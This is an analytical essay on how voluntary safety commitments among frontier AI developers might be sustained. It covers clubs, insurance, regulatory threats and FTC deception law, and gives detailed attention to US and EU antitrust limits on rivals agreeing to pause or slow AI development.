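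Responsible Care did not check its members' conduct. Membership made a company look responsible, which was most useful to companies with something to hide. King and Lenox found that companies were more likely to belong if they had higher emissions than others in their line of business, or if they were in a dirtier line of business. A White House ceremony or a shared safety label could similarly attract the AI developers that most need good publicity.

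Safety knowledge is an awkward benefit to reserve for members. If the club denies a careless outsider a good method of detecting dangerous behaviour, the outsider's models become more dangerous for everybody. Members could instead share the method widely and reserve benefits that outsiders can safely do without, such as a government contract or a seat on the committee that writes technical standards.

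In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a stronger kind of club for climate policy. Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon and charge a small, uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. In his model, only small groups with little effect on emissions were stable without penalties. With small tariffs, a large group could hold together and cut emissions deeply.

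A version with ten developers shows why. Suppose that each member makes every outsider lose 0.4, perhaps by refusing to do business with it.

| Others who join | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

A developer that expects at least seven others to join does better by joining them. A smaller club cannot penalize outsiders enough, so every developer prefers to stay out. The penalty turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, so the club still has to convince developers that enough others will join.

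Whether a club amounts to enforcement depends on what outsiders lose. A developer that misses a benefit the club created is no worse off than if the club had never existed. A tariff, which only governments can impose, takes away trade the outsider already had. Nordhaus's club therefore relies on enforcement, though the penalty also falls on countries that never promised anything. Companies that jointly refused to deal with a rival would exert similar pressure without public authority.

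### Insurers and customers

Insurance gave nuclear operators a financial interest in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every operator must contribute if an accident at any US reactor causes more damage than that reactor's own insurance covers. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that operators set up INPO because of this shared liability, and that a plant outside it would find insurance nearly impossible to get. World Nuclear News reports that INPO's scores also affect what a plant pays the industry's collective insurer.

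Suppose that a safeguard costs a developer 3.5 and reduces the chance of an accident costing 100 from 10% to 2%. The expected saving is 8, so a developer that would bear the whole cost of an accident adopts the safeguard. If ten developers share the cost of accidents equally, the developer itself saves only 0.8, so without inspection it would not adopt the safeguard and accidents would be more likely. But the safeguard would save the other nine developers 7.2 between them, which gives them a strong reason to inspect the developer and charge it a higher premium if it is careless.

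No US law makes AI developers pay for one another's accidents, so they have less reason than nuclear operators to pay for inspections of their rivals. An ordinary insurer could still offer lower premiums to developers that pass an audit. But it would struggle to estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened, and it would charge only for losses it might have to pay. Its premiums would therefore be too low for disasters large enough to bankrupt both the developer and the insurer, which are the kind that safety commitments are mainly meant to prevent.

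Customers apply pressure for similar reasons and with similar limits. A bank that connects a model to its systems wants to know that the model will not damage them, and may pay more for evidence of this. It has much less reason to pay for a safeguard that prevents a stranger from using the model to design a virus. Responsible Care has a better record on accidents than on pollution, which suggests that it matters whether the harm falls on the company paying for the safeguard or on others.

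An insurer can detect carelessness through an audit and punish it with a higher premium. Customers usually detect little themselves, but they can reward a company that looks safe or leave one after a scandal.

### Do recruits reward safer companies?

Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on rewards of this kind, especially from recruits who tell rival companies why they chose Anthropic. Amodei also describes two ways Anthropic could make the industry safer without anyone rewarding it. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and its analyses of risk can help the public oversee the industry.

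Mowshowitz, on thezvi, worries that the reasons recruits give rivals for choosing Anthropic could mislead them about what recruits want. Someone who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to mention its safety practices whether or not they affected the choice. This false impression might do good for a while, but rivals would lose interest if they found out.

Google offers an independent test of whether employees can take the place of an enforcer. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (Wildeford, 2025) recounts that after employees protested in 2018 about a military project, the company promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Staff who are hard to replace can evidently win a commitment from a large company, but these employees had too little influence to preserve it. Google dismissed employees who protested about a later government contract, and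 in 2025 it withdrew the promise, citing competition and world politics.

Anthropic's history supports this. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause, and it was still able to sell shares to the public that November. Investors and recruits may have accepted its reasons or cared more about its other practices. Either way, in a race to the top, a company can benefit from adopting a commitment without losing much when it gives one up.

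The reward also depends on what outsiders can see. A published policy or a team of evaluators can help a company recruit, but outsiders may never learn that it decided not to run a risky experiment. Embedded evaluators could make more of a company's conduct visible.

The objection that Anthropic also speeds up the race is harder to answer with evidence, because nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic. Suppose other companies copy its practices and this cuts the risk of disaster by a quarter. If Anthropic's presence at the frontier also leaves everyone less time to solve safety problems, and this raises the risk by a third, the two effects cancel. Neither Amodei nor his critics have measured either effect. Amodei says that a company can still influence others to some extent when it is not in the lead. Mowshowitz counters that Anthropic could therefore race less hard and keep some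 of the benefit.

Amodei now wants legislation to supplement these rewards, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### The threat of law

Companies often regulate themselves in the hope of avoiding stricter regulation. But Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often bears the consequences if self-regulation fails, so each company can leave the effort to the others.

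How well the threat of regulation works depends on what would trigger it. Suppose each of the ten developers would lose 5 under a new law, and each developer that adopts the safeguard makes the law 10 percentage points less likely. Adopting then saves a developer 0.5 on average, less than the 2.5 it loses by adopting. If the government will instead pass the law as soon as any developer fails to adopt, a developer that expects the other nine to adopt loses 5 by refusing and saves only 2.5. A clear and demanding condition is therefore a much better threat than a general warning that regulation may follow, but politicians rarely state such a condition.

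The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could act against a single badly run plant, so a careless operator could not leave the rest of the industry to bear the consequences. The European Commission can similarly fine an individual AI developer under the AI Act. The threat of a law puts no pressure on a company that wants the law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would welcome rules that bound his rivals, so the threat mainly affects developers that expect to lose from such rules.

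Voluntary commitments can also gain legal weight without a new law. Wildeford explains that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. If most frontier developers test whether their models can help with biological weapons, a developer that skips the test and causes harm will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care, even if it never signed a commitment.

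A negligence suit can punish a careless developer, but only after someone has suffered harm and traced it to that developer. The developer's lawyers can also cite weak industry practice in its defence, although American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. A lawsuit also can't help after a disaster that leaves nobody able to sue.

### When a broken promise is deception

US regulators can act against a company that has misled its customers before any accident happens. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against deceptive practices in commerce. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is important enough to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

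The US Federal Trade Commission has used its power to act against deceptive business practices on companies that broke voluntary promises about privacy. In 2011, it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then allowing others to see it. Facebook settled and accepted an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. The commission later accused Facebook of violating the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

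An AI developer could face a similar case if it advertised that outside experts test every model before release, then released one that nobody outside had tested. The claim would be specific, customers might rely on it, and the commission could show that it was false. A successful case would be enforcement in the full sense, because a public authority would be punishing the company, although the offence would be misleading customers rather than endangering the public.

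Many safety commitments would be much harder to use as the basis for a deception claim. The Seoul promise on deployment is too vague for a breach to be obvious. A promise to governments about pausing development may have no influence on what customers buy. A company could also say that it described its plans honestly and later changed them. If it announces the change before acting, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, there may be no deception.

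The penalty may also come too late. For a first offence of this kind, the commission can usually obtain only an order to stop. It can seek large fines if the company then violates that order. Eight years passed between the accusation against Facebook and the $5 billion settlement. Investigators would also have to discover the breach. Deception law gives them no inspectors inside AI companies, so they would probably depend on employees who report wrongdoing or on evaluators such as METR.

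## Does competition law allow rivals to agree on safety?

The Federal Trade Commission can act against AI developers for agreements they make with one another, as well as for breaking promises to their customers. Under US competition law, usually called antitrust law, agreements between rivals are suspect because rivals can use them to raise prices or offer customers less. Developers that agree to delay new AI models are offering customers less, at least for a time.

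On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on slowing down, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development, which made the subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They object only to the companies slowing down together. They accept that AI may be dangerous, as Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes, and they do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

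### What makes an agreement unlawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to prove that rivals agreed on something and that the agreement restrained trade unreasonably.

A company that delays a model on its own has made no agreement, so Anthropic's six-week delay raises no problem under Section 1. A conditional commitment is riskier. If Anthropic promised to wait 60 days if OpenAI did too, and OpenAI accepted, a court could treat the exchange as an offer and an acceptance. The FTC has even acted against an offer that no rival accepted. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, which had proposed an end to a price war on a call with investors.

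Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, finds the same difficulty in OpenAI's charter, which promises that OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but the other project would presumably have to consent to its help, and the two would then have an agreement.

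The plaintiffs in the subscribers' case rely mainly on Altman, Musk and Hassabis's public support for Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged strong competitive pressure against slowing down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Praise for an essay that set no dates or limits seems weak evidence of an agreement, but the plaintiffs may look for better evidence in the companies' private messages. In late October the two sides were still arguing over whether SpaceXAI could leave the case for arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*).

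If a plaintiff proves an agreement, US courts judge it in one of two ways. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, are illegal *per se*, which means that courts condemn them without asking whether anyone suffered or whether the companies meant well. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", which has three steps. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can then show that it also benefited competition, for example by making a better product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the benefit in a less restrictive way.

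Nobody knows which method a court would apply to a joint pause. Felstead considers a scheme in which developers tell one another when a model fails a safety test and then all stop work until they have dealt with the risk. He thinks this might be the most useful form of cooperation available, but that a court could easily see it as a restriction of output, a classic offence under the Sherman Act. But courts usually condemn outright only conduct they know well, and no US court has ruled on a pause in AI development.

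Safety is hard to use as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an ethics rule that stopped members of the National Society of Professional Engineers from competing on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court held that a defence cannot rest on the claim that competition is itself harmful. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey of antitrust experts, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), argues that this case may prevent courts and agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

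Developers could answer that a safer model is a better product. This argument would be most convincing for safeguards that protect customers, such as one that keeps a model from deleting their files, and less convincing for safeguards that mainly protect other people, which the market is also least likely to provide.

### From threat reports to a common speed

The legal risk of cooperation rises as it gets closer to deciding what each company sells and when.

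| Form of cooperation | Legal risk in the US | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing technical information about threats | Low | Commercial plans could slip into the exchange |
| Common testing standards | Low to moderate | The standard could shut out some rivals |
| Joint rules on release | High | Customers may have to wait for products |
| An agreed pace of development | Highest | Rivals stop competing to improve their models |

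The model for the first row is a policy statement that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in April 2014. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the agencies thought properly designed sharing of cyberattack information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant technical details, such as an attack's signature or a way to block it, not prices, costs, output or business plans. A year later, Congress exempted such exchanges from antitrust law when companies make them for cybersecurity.

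AI developers could share similar information. One could warn the others about a phrase that gets past its model's safeguards, and they could fix their own models without learning anything about the first developer's plans. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that in March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement to share information.

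The 2014 reasoning does not easily extend to the pace of releases. A developer that tells its rivals it will hold a model back until March has disclosed its output and strategy, which the agencies distinguished from technical information. The rivals learn that they can take longer too without falling behind. A single disclosure can also contain both kinds of information. If a developer reports that an unreleased model has learned to break into computer systems, it gives a useful warning, but it also reveals how capable its next product is and hints at a delay.

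Common tests carry less legal risk than joint rules on release because they leave each company free to decide what to release. The meetings on standards that the White House Accord calls for probably fall into this lower-risk category, but presidential approval does not exempt them from competition law. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies, which had argued that federal officials knew about their scheme to support prices.

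OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already publicly released. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators may explain this limit. Both companies also had trade secrets to protect, so the limit is weak evidence that competition law deterred them.

### Contracts, payments and boycotts

Competition law also affects whether developers could keep a deep agreement. Companies can normally ask a court to enforce a contract, as Barrett noted, but courts will not enforce one that unlawfully restrains trade. Antitrust law is therefore one reason developers that want a pause, like states, have nobody to enforce their agreement.

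Some substitutes for enforcement raise similar legal problems. If a group paid a reluctant developer to delay a model, the payment would resemble those that drug makers made to rivals to delay cheaper versions of their medicines. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that such payments could violate antitrust law. A club whose members all refused to deal with outsiders, like the one in the earlier example, could be engaging in an unlawful boycott.

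### The position in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". It also covers looser coordination. In a discussion of pricing software, Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports a European Commission official's view that the Commission can act on an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

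European law is more explicit than American law about when an agreement may restrict competition. The agreement must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, and consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. The agreement must also restrict competition no more than necessary and must not eliminate it in a substantial part of the market.

Two decisions indicate how these rules might apply to AI. In 1999 the Commission allowed the makers of nearly all washing machines sold in Europe to stop producing their least efficient models, and it counted the reduction in pollution in the agreement's favour. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the others. A shared minimum safety standard looks more like the washing machine agreement,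 provided that any developer may exceed it. An agreed limit on the speed of AI development is harder to classify, because it restricts technical development, as the diesel agreement did, but offers a public benefit, as the washing machine agreement did.

A 2023 EU regulation gives joint research a safe harbour, but it does not protect agreements to limit output. An American exemption would not bind the European Commission, so developers that sell in Europe would need to comply with both American and EU competition law.

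### The request for an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one, and OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Some senators had tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

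Officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, meaning that the leading companies would gain protection from competitors. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought that existing law left enough room for cooperation, and he offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concrete concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that, according to Woodward, none had asked for a meeting by September 17, but that his department was considering an update of the 2014 statement. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. They may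 have gone to other offices first, or to Woodward's after September 17.

Two officials from the Biden administration reached much the same conclusion. Lina Khan, who had led the FTC, said existing laws covered dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who had led the antitrust division, said genuine work on safety needed no exemption because the law did not prohibit it. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November survey also opposed an exemption, but many of them wanted guidance from the agencies.

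By early December 2026 neither agency appeared to have issued any guidance on safety cooperation between AI developers. The agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on cooperation among competitors, which dated from 2000, in December 2024. In July 2026 they were working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A Justice Department memo of December 3 concerns how companies control their own use of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

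Developers could also ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. No letter on AI safety seems to have appeared, although the department relaunched the programme on July 8. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) points out that four weeks later the department withdrew a letter it had given a shareholder advisory firm in 1987. A letter also does not stop customers from suing, and those who win an antitrust case can usually collect three times their losses.

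### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies share Ferguson's worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. David Sacks had also suspected the leading developers of seeking rules that would protect them. The best economic argument for this suspicion is that safety work has fixed costs. If testing and audits cost every company $30 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion and 30% for one that takes in $100 million.

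Companies have used safety standards against competitors. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the US National Fire Protection Association with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic pipes. The steel-pipe makers said plastic was a fire hazard. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and the Supreme Court held in 1988 that the steel-pipe makers could be liable.

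Rules can exempt small companies. California's law on safety frameworks, for example, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a company with little revenue can still train a dangerous model, so an exemption based on size gives up some safety. Large developers could instead publish their tests and tools. If that cut the cost to $5 million, the small company would spend 5% of its revenue instead of 30%.

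The objection is weaker against a voluntary slowdown, because if only the leading companies slow down, everyone else has time to catch up. Ferguson has a stronger case against the combination he was criticising, regulation plus an exemption from competition law, because the regulation could hold back other companies while the exemption let the leaders coordinate. Developers that want an exemption could answer him by limiting it to technical safety information, admitting smaller companies to the talks and publishing what they agree.

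### How much of the obstacle is the law itself?

The law does little to stop developers from sharing threat information or agreeing on tests, and they already do some of both. Legal uncertainty probably matters most for joint testing of unreleased models and for common rules on release, which might survive a lawsuit but could be expensive to defend.

In the example of ten developers, full adoption of the safeguard is worth 6.5 to each. Suppose losing an antitrust case would cost each of them 40. If they see a 10% chance of losing, the expected cost is 4 and the agreement is still worth signing. At 20%, the expected cost is 8 and they would refuse, even though a court would probably uphold the agreement. Guidance that lowered the chance to 5% would cut the expected cost to 2.

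In the United States, competition law itself is a serious obstacle to rivals agreeing on a pace of development. Agency guidance could not remove it, because the agencies can only say what they will prosecute, and an exemption has to come from Congress. Congress could also set the pace by statute, and developers could then comply without making any agreement with their rivals.

If an exemption from competition law covered the pause itself, developers could sign a contract with penalties and sue any rival that broke it, though this would not end free-riding. Amodei's waiver covers only conversations, so developers could discuss a pause freely but would have no way to enforce one.
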